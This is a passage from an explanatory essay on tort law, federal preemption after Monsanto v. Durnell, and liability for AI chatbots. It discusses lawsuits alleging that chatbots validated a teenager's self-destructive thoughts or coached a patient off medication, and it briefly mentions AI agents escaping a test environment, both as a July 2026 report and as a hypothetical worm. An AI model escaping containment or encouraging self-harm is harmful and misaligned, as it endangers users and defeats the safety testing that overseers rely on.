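In 2020 the EPA repeated its cancer finding in an interim decision on whether to keep glyphosate registered. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups challenged the decision, and in June 2022 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that the finding lacked "substantial evidence". The EPA had said it could not decide whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the judges could not reconcile this with its conclusion that the chemical was "not likely" to cause cancer. They also found that the agency had discounted tumors in laboratory animals in ways its own guidelines did not support.

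The court canceled the human health part of the decision, and the EPA withdrew the rest that September. The judges did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. Roundup stayed on sale with the same label, because its registration did not depend on the interim decision.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, had described this kind of problem in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). She argued that science usually can't fully answer an agency's question, often for the reasons Weinberg gave, and that the agency then makes a policy choice and presents it as science. Agencies have good reasons to do this, because judges defer to technical findings, as the Supreme Court did in a case about buried nuclear waste, and politicians can say that the experts decided.

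The EPA's move from "we can't tell" to "not likely" looks like an example. When studies of people are inconclusive, someone has to decide whether users or manufacturers should bear the uncertainty. Deciding whether to count tumors that appear only at very high doses is partly the same kind of choice. IARC makes such choices too, since its category for glyphosate depends on rules for combining limited evidence from people with stronger evidence from animals.

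Wagner's argument suggests that the EPA could have written its finding better by stating separately what the studies showed, what they left open, and why it thought a warning was unjustified while the question remained open. The argument doesn't show that the EPA got the answer wrong. Nor does it show bad faith, because scientists may not notice how much judgment a technical guideline contains.

### What *Durnell* decided

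John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A St. Louis jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn him about cancer. Monsanto argued that federal pesticide law preempted this claim, and most lower courts had rejected the argument. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted it 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

The case depended on a clause that forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" those under federal law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion reasoned as follows:

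1. A state injury claim counts as a state requirement. Both sides agreed on this, since a company that must pay for omitting a warning is in effect required to include it.
2. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must determine that the label contains every necessary health warning. The manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or demands a change, so the approved label is a federal requirement.
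3. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning that the approved label lacked. Federal law therefore displaced it.

Kavanaugh relied heavily on a 2008 ruling that read a nearly identical clause about medical devices the same way. Durnell worried that new evidence might emerge after the EPA approved a label. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, and that anyone can petition the EPA to change or cancel a registration and go to court if it refuses.

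Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had misidentified the federal requirement. Federal law prohibits selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, and Missouri law requires much the same, so in her view Durnell's claim added nothing to the federal requirement. The statute also provides that registration is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance (evidence that the other side can rebut) and is no defense if the label breaks federal law. Jackson cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999 without a warning that the product could leak onto the user. A year later, the agency penalized Monsanto for selling the product with that label.

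The majority answered that the clause about registration concerns enforcement by the EPA, not injury suits. Jackson also pointed out that the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval at least six times, including once for a Bayer subsidiary. Kavanaugh thought a cancer warning needed approval, but said that even if Monsanto could have added one without it, a state that required the warning would still be adding to federal law.

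Neither opinion depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Court decided only whose answer to that question governs the label. The majority described the EPA's findings since 1991 and noted the Ninth Circuit's ruling only in a brief citation. Mother Jones reported that the decision was based on a 2013 study ghostwritten by Monsanto, but the opinion cites no such study. Kavanaugh relied on the EPA's approval of a label without a cancer warning and did not examine whether the agency should have approved it. If the EPA later required a cancer warning, the same reasoning would oblige Monsanto to print it.

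Other kinds of claim seem to have survived, because the Court ruled only on the failure to warn. In a 2005 pesticide case, it had said that duties to design and test products with care are not labeling requirements. States can still ban a pesticide outright. Bayer argues that *Durnell* also blocks claims about defective design and negligence, while plaintiffs' lawyers disagree, according to The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*. On October 29, in the first Roundup trial after the ruling, a St. Louis jury rejected such claims by three women. One defeat doesn't show that these claims are hopeless, but most lawsuits and the plaintiffs' main successes had relied on failure-to-warn claims.

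### What the lawsuits uncovered

In *Science at the Bar* (1995), Sheila Jasanoff argued that courts help shape what counts as knowledge. They decide who is an expert and which questions matter, and their procedures can bring out assumptions that scientists left unstated. She doubted the idea that mainstream science already has an answer and that judges only need to keep bad experts from the jury. In her view, a judge who applies *Daubert* also helps define good science.

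The Roundup litigation supports much of this. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained internal Monsanto emails suggesting that its employees had helped write a paper that found glyphosate safe and was published in 2000 under outside scientists' names. Regulators and other researchers cited it for years. The journal retracted it in December 2025, citing "serious ethical concerns regarding the independence and accountability of the authors" (Iowa Public Radio, *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement*, 2026). The paper reviewed other people's studies, so its retraction does not show that those studies were wrong. But readers had trusted the review without knowing who helped write it, and the EPA had not discovered Monsanto's apparent role.

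Litigation can also compromise experts' independence. Soon after the classification, Christopher Portier, who had advised IARC's panel on glyphosate, became a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. He may be right, as may the scientists Monsanto paid, but the lawsuits left fewer well-informed people with no stake in the answer.

### One regulator or many juries

A single regulator can examine far more evidence than a jury, and it applies the same rule to everyone. Two juries can hear similar evidence, and one may award $2 billion while the other awards nothing. A jury also hears from one sick person without hearing from the farmer who would switch to a more poisonous weedkiller if glyphosate disappeared. The statute requires the EPA to weigh costs and benefits for all users. Warnings can also do harm, because people who see a cancer warning on everything may ignore the ones that matter.

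These are good reasons to let the EPA choose a label's wording, but weaker reasons to let that choice decide an injured person's claim. The agency relies heavily on data from the manufacturer, and Durnell's lawyer argued that it works with less information than the Food and Drug Administration does, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). By law, the EPA reviews each pesticide only every 15 years, and it still has not replaced the cancer finding that the Ninth Circuit rejected more than four years ago. President Trump's February 2026 order to promote glyphosate production also puts the agency's independence in doubt.

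Lawsuits give a company a reason to look for problems that the regulator has missed, and they give plaintiffs access to its files. Jackson quoted an earlier ruling that such suits can be "a catalyst" for better labels. They can also pay injured people, which registering a pesticide cannot do. However, much of the useful information in the Roundup cases came from documents exchanged before trial, and the verdicts added little to what anyone knew about lymphoma. Juries therefore seem more valuable for exposing and punishing a company's conduct than for finding out whether a chemical causes cancer.

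A legislature could keep some of these benefits without letting juries decide what labels must say. It could allow injury claims when a company has hidden evidence from the regulator, or pay victims from a fund, as Congress did for childhood vaccines in 1986. Under *Durnell*, someone who can prove that Roundup caused their cancer may still have no claim over the missing warning, and Congress has not provided a substitute.

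### If a federal AI approval displaced state claims

Suppose Congress combined an approval procedure for AI models, such as the one in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, with a preemption clause. Suppose also that a federal agency approved a model, and a criminal later used it in an attack that a stricter safeguard would have stopped. If the clause covered safeguards, victims could not argue under state law that the developer should have added one that the agency had not required. The agency's judgment about the model's safety would prevail in court even if it was wrong.

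How many claims an AI statute blocked would depend on its wording. The pesticide clause covers only labeling and packaging. The medical device clause covers any requirement that "relates to the safety or effectiveness of the device", so it can also block claims about design. The law firm Dechert (2026) expects *Durnell* to help companies in other industries with similar clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. An AI statute that copied the pesticide clause would still let people sue over a dangerous design (see the next section), while one that copied the device clause might not.

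What the agency had examined would also matter. In the 2005 case, farmers could sue over a pesticide that had damaged their crops, and Kavanaugh explained that the EPA had not reviewed whether the product worked. He stressed that the EPA had made a specific determination about cancer warnings for glyphosate. By that logic, if the National Security Agency had tested a model only for hacking, its approval should not block a claim that the same model encouraged a teenager's suicide. And if a model reached the market only because the agency's 30 days had run out, the developer would have no determination to rely on. Congress could still write a clause that blocked both claims, so a statute that specified which risks an approval covers would be safer.

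New evidence would be a bigger problem for AI than for pesticides. Glyphosate has not changed since the EPA first registered it in 1974, yet the agency has struggled to keep its assessment current. AI models and the attacks on them change quickly, as happened with Fable 5. If an approval blocked lawsuits until the agency reopened it, a developer that learned of a serious flaw the day after approval would have little financial reason to report the flaw. The statute would need to require developers to report such flaws promptly and end the protection for any developer that withheld a report.

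## Chatbot injury lawsuits and the design of AI products

No federal agency has to approve a chatbot before people use it, so no approval displaces injury claims the way *Durnell* displaced claims over Roundup's label. People who say a chatbot hurt them can sue under ordinary state law, and many have. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a chatbot injury case, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what chatbots did are still allegations.

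### Negligence and the two design tests

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused her injury. A product liability claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct, so in principle even a careful company can lose one. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object, but that some states might well classify AI systems as products.

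American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. A parked car that catches fire fails this test, and jurors can decide that without expert testimony. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to propose a reasonable alternative design that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

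The test depends on the state. California lets a plaintiff use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. If she chooses risk-utility and shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's highest court chose the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and refused to require plaintiffs to propose an alternative design. Courts in the two states could therefore reach opposite conclusions about identical software even if they agreed on the facts.

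### Memory and a human-like manner

Consider a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend or partner. It remembers earlier conversations and talks like a person.

Users like a chatbot's memory because it saves them from repeating themselves. Under the consumer expectations test, a plaintiff could argue that no ordinary parent expects an app that remembers weeks of a child's despair to keep chatting as before. The company would reply that people have no settled expectations about such a new product. That reply has some force in California, where courts use the test only in cases jurors can judge from everyday experience.

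Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff might propose switching off memory for minors. But a chatbot without memory can't detect that a user's messages have been getting darker for a month. It might be better to keep the memory and use it to alert a parent or offer a crisis line. To compare these designs, jurors would need to know how often each one catches a real crisis and how often it raises a false alarm. Often only the company can measure those rates, and it may never have done so.

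A companion app's human-like manner is harder to challenge under the consumer expectations test, because people who download an artificial friend expect it to act like one. The plaintiff would need a narrower claim, for example that users expect warmth but don't expect the app to discourage them from confiding in their families. Under the risk-utility test, the company could say that a companion without a human manner is a different product, just as a car with a fixed roof is not a convertible. Courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole category of product. This defense is weaker for a general assistant like ChatGPT, since a flatter tone would make little difference to someone who wants help with homework.

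California's legislature has made part of this choice itself. Since January 2026, its companion chatbot law has required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. A plaintiff can point to a breach of those rules without asking a jury to invent a standard, but the rules barely cover a chatbot's memory or warmth.

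### *Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and that her son had become dependent on one of them. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

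In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to the boy's death. Her ruling may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and several others on undisclosed terms.

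Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They blame ChatGPT's memory, its human-like empathy and its tendency to agree with users. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that it validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". A manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager will confide in a chatbot. OpenAI may have a stronger defense on causation, because the Raines, like the Roundup plaintiffs, must show that a general danger caused the harm in one case.

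The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result. Their argument about an alternative design is unusually concrete. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

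That is good evidence that a firm limit on medical advice was feasible, but feasibility is only half of the test. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. A model that refused every question about prescriptions would also fail to warn someone that two drugs are dangerous together. The family would do better to propose a narrow rule, such as never helping a patient stop a prescribed drug without a doctor. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and says Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

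Other plaintiffs say a ChatGPT user hurt someone else. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime. In such cases, a court must also decide whether the developer could foresee the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about this, as they do about gun makers and mass shootings.

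### States as plaintiffs

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, a procedural win for Florida (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (a court order that applies while the case continues). According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from encouraging minors to use ChatGPT, giving its technology human attributes, using "tricks" to prolong conversations past a dangerous point, and developing new models without outside safeguards. The state court had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

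Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints share large passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state suing under consumer law usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's death. That makes its case easier to win, but a win would also be weaker evidence on whether chatbots cause suicides.

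### How a jury judged Instagram's design

The closest thing to a chatbot verdict comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms as a child, and awarded her millions of dollars. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for other people's content, so her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling instead.

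The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, and whether the company had failed to warn her. The judge told them not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. The jurors did not have to describe a safer Instagram or rank its features by danger, so an engineer trying to comply with the verdict would not know what to change first.

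On June 9 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Mondaq, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". That standard requires only that a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion. She also found that a 2024 Supreme Court decision protecting platforms' choices about which posts to carry did not apply, because it did not address harm from design features.

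Meta expects to win on appeal. Its best argument is probably that design and content are hard to separate, since few people would scroll endlessly through posts that bored them. If the higher courts agree, they could throw out the verdict without finding that Instagram is safe for children.

A Meta victory under Section 230 would help chatbot makers less, because a chatbot generates its own text. The First Amendment may matter more to them. Engineers can remove endless scrolling from Instagram without changing any posts, but a chatbot's warmth consists of the words it produces, so an order to make it less warm would look much more like an order about speech. Memory is easier to regulate as design, because a company can switch it off without changing what the chatbot may say.

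### Fuller's spider web

Some plaintiffs want courts to restrict the development of AI models, not just award compensation or require a safer feature. On November 12, four nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. The eight states want a court order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

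Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, explained why courts struggle with such requests in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He thought courts are distinctive because people take part in them by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor. This works when a dispute has a few separate issues, but works badly for what he called polycentric problems, in which every part depends on the others, like the strands of a spider web. One of his examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get a particular Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne and everything else, so a judge can't hear arguments about each painting in turn.

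A court-ordered halt to AI development would affect many more people: the companies' competitors, including those in China, as well as researchers and patients who might benefit from better models. Most of them would not be in court. The judge would also have to decide when a model was safe enough for work to resume, which is the risk acceptance criterion that the EU's legislators avoided writing. The question of whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death may be painful and uncertain, but the family and the company can both present evidence on it.

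Fuller admitted that almost every case is polycentric to some degree. American judges have also taken on problems he would have thought unsuitable. In 1976 his Harvard colleague Abram Chayes described how federal judges were supervising the reform of schools and prisons for years, with help from outside experts. A judge could do something similar with an AI company, perhaps by appointing a technical monitor. But the judges Chayes described could usually point to a violated constitutional right, while a judge in the nonprofits' case would have only a broad statute about unfair business practices.

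A settlement can deal with interdependent parts more easily than a ruling can. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $18 billion over ten years, ending a trial in its second week. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* describes the terms for teenagers, which include a two-hour daily limit, a curfew from midnight to 6 a.m. and hidden like counts. An independent auditor will monitor compliance. About 30% of the money depends on Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum, a condition no jury could have written. But the recommendation algorithm remains the default, endless scrolling can stay, and the money goes to state governments, which have no duty to spend it on the children or families concerned.

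### Galanter on who settles

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", who go often. Someone hurt in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the driver's insurer is a repeat player. The crash victim mostly cares about the money. The insurer also cares about the legal rules that will govern its next thousand cases, so it can settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts it and fight those likely to produce a rule that helps it. Over time, published law can come to favor repeat players even if every judge is fair.

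The chatbot and social media cases partly fit this pattern. Character Technologies and Google settled after Conway had ruled against them on whether the app was a product, so no appeals court reviewed that question. Snap and TikTok settled before the Los Angeles trial. Meta is appealing that verdict even though the award is small for a company of its size, presumably because a favorable ruling on Section 230 would be worth much more. Meta settled the states' case for at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

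A company facing a grieving parent may also settle for more ordinary reasons, such as avoiding publicity or an enormous award, whatever it thinks about precedent. The plaintiffs are also less isolated than Galanter's crash victim. Tech Justice Law (2026) says it helped bring early suits against Character Technologies and now represents several people suing OpenAI, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The group has its own interest in winning good rules, as do the states. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that Florida stayed out of the Meta deal because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

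If Galanter's theory holds for the coordinated cases in San Francisco, we can expect OpenAI to settle the ones with the most damaging chat logs and take to trial those in which the user had ignored repeated warnings. Its win rate would then be as poor a measure of ChatGPT's dangers as Bayer's is of glyphosate's.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that help determine when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on regulation. Lawsuits cost less to administer because courts act only after someone is hurt, and they work better if companies know more about their risks than officials do. Regulation works better if companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or might never be sued for it.

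| Factor | A chatbot injures its user | A model helps cause an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company, which has the logs and test results | Perhaps nobody, though officials may have intelligence on attackers |
| Could the company pay? | Usually | No |
| Could it escape a suit? | Sometimes, if the family never sees the chats | Quite likely, because the model's role may be untraceable |
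| Which costs less to administer? | Probably lawsuits | Regulation costs more upfront, but little compared with the harm |

Lawsuits look quite suitable for injuries to users but unsuitable as the main protection against epidemics. Shavell thought that many dangers call for a combination of lawsuits and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about AI. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they value lawsuits as a stopgap and as a reason for companies to do more than the rules require.

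They also describe a case between the two columns of the table, in which researchers testing a model have it create a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents themselves escaped from a test, though the known damage was far smaller. A company could be liable for such an escape under existing negligence law, and the owners of the machines could probably trace it. But if the damage were big enough, judges might limit the company's liability because they considered it unfairly large, or the company might go bankrupt.

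### One rule, two experts, opposite verdicts

Reasonable care sounds vague, but in 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed it as an inequality, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Jurors rarely see the formula, but lawyers and economists often use it to explain what negligence means.

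Suppose a developer could delay a model for three months, at a cost of $500 million, and thereby prevent a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. It releases the model on time, the attack happens, and the victims sue. Both sides agree on the cost of the delay and the loss from the attack, and each calls an expert to testify about how likely the attack had looked before the release.

| Witness | Probability | Probability × loss | Cost of delay | Was the developer negligent? |
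|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | $100 million | $500 million | No |
| Expert B | 2% | $2 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The verdict changes at 0.5%, which is the cost divided by the loss. As in the Roundup trials, the jury would have to choose between expert witnesses on a question that specialists have not resolved.

Jurors don't need the exact probability, though. Whether experts put it at 1% or 10%, the developer should have waited. If a $5 million safeguard could have stopped the attack, omitting it would be negligent at any probability above 0.005%, so even Expert A's estimate would be high enough. Negligence law can therefore enforce inexpensive precautions despite deep disagreement about AI risk. It is least reliable for expensive ones, such as delaying or abandoning a model, which are also the most disputed.

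Jurors also know that the harm happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), an experiment about whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods. Of the participants who judged in advance, 24% thought it should. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city was negligent for not paying. Expert B would probably seem more convincing after a disaster than before it, even if Expert A's estimate had been sensible.

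### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because they could not pay for the harm afterward. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. Weil would also hold developers of dangerous systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance so that they could pay.

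Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage that the developer could never pay for. The expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose the flaw also has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident with $50 million of damage. To make the developer face the whole expected loss, the court would have to add $10 billion to the $50 million, because the developer would pay it only one time in ten. A developer that expected this would have a strong reason to look for the flaw, and so would its insurer.

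American law makes such an award difficult. States usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 200 times the compensation. Supporters can reply that the Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm. But it ruled in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people who aren't in the case, and that would include most victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

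The proposal also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which experts dispute. If the chance is one in a million, the right punitive award falls from $10 billion to $100 million. If it is one in a thousand, the award rises to $100 billion. A jury would have little evidence for choosing among figures that differ by a factor of 1,000. Insurers could help by pricing the risk, since they lose money if they guess badly, but they have no claims history for AI catastrophes.

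Not every disaster will follow a smaller one. A chatbot that harms vulnerable users will probably produce many cases, but a model might help someone make a biological weapon without any earlier sign of danger. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so Weil's approach would need strict reporting rules to work. For accidents that happen in public, it still seems more promising than ordinary damages, because it would make developers consider how much worse those accidents could have been.

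### Europe's directive and the American bills

The EU has changed its liability law more modestly. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It classifies software, including AI, as a product, whereas American judges still have to decide case by case whether it is one. Injured people can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect", a standard that resembles the consumer expectations test. Courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

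The directive mainly makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. In the Raine case, a rule like this would put more pressure on OpenAI to explain how its model worked.

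The directive is much less useful for catastrophes. It provides for compensation but not punitive damages, and it doesn't cover property used only for work, so businesses could not use it to recover most of the cost of a cyberattack. A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defense. Because information is not itself a product under the preamble, a European chatbot maker could also argue, much as Character Technologies did in Florida, that the complaint is really about words.

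In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and missing warnings, while letting states keep stronger protections. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would instead protect developers from suits over mistakes that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models. This safe harbor resembles the one Dean Ball proposed, but it requires disclosure instead of certification. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.
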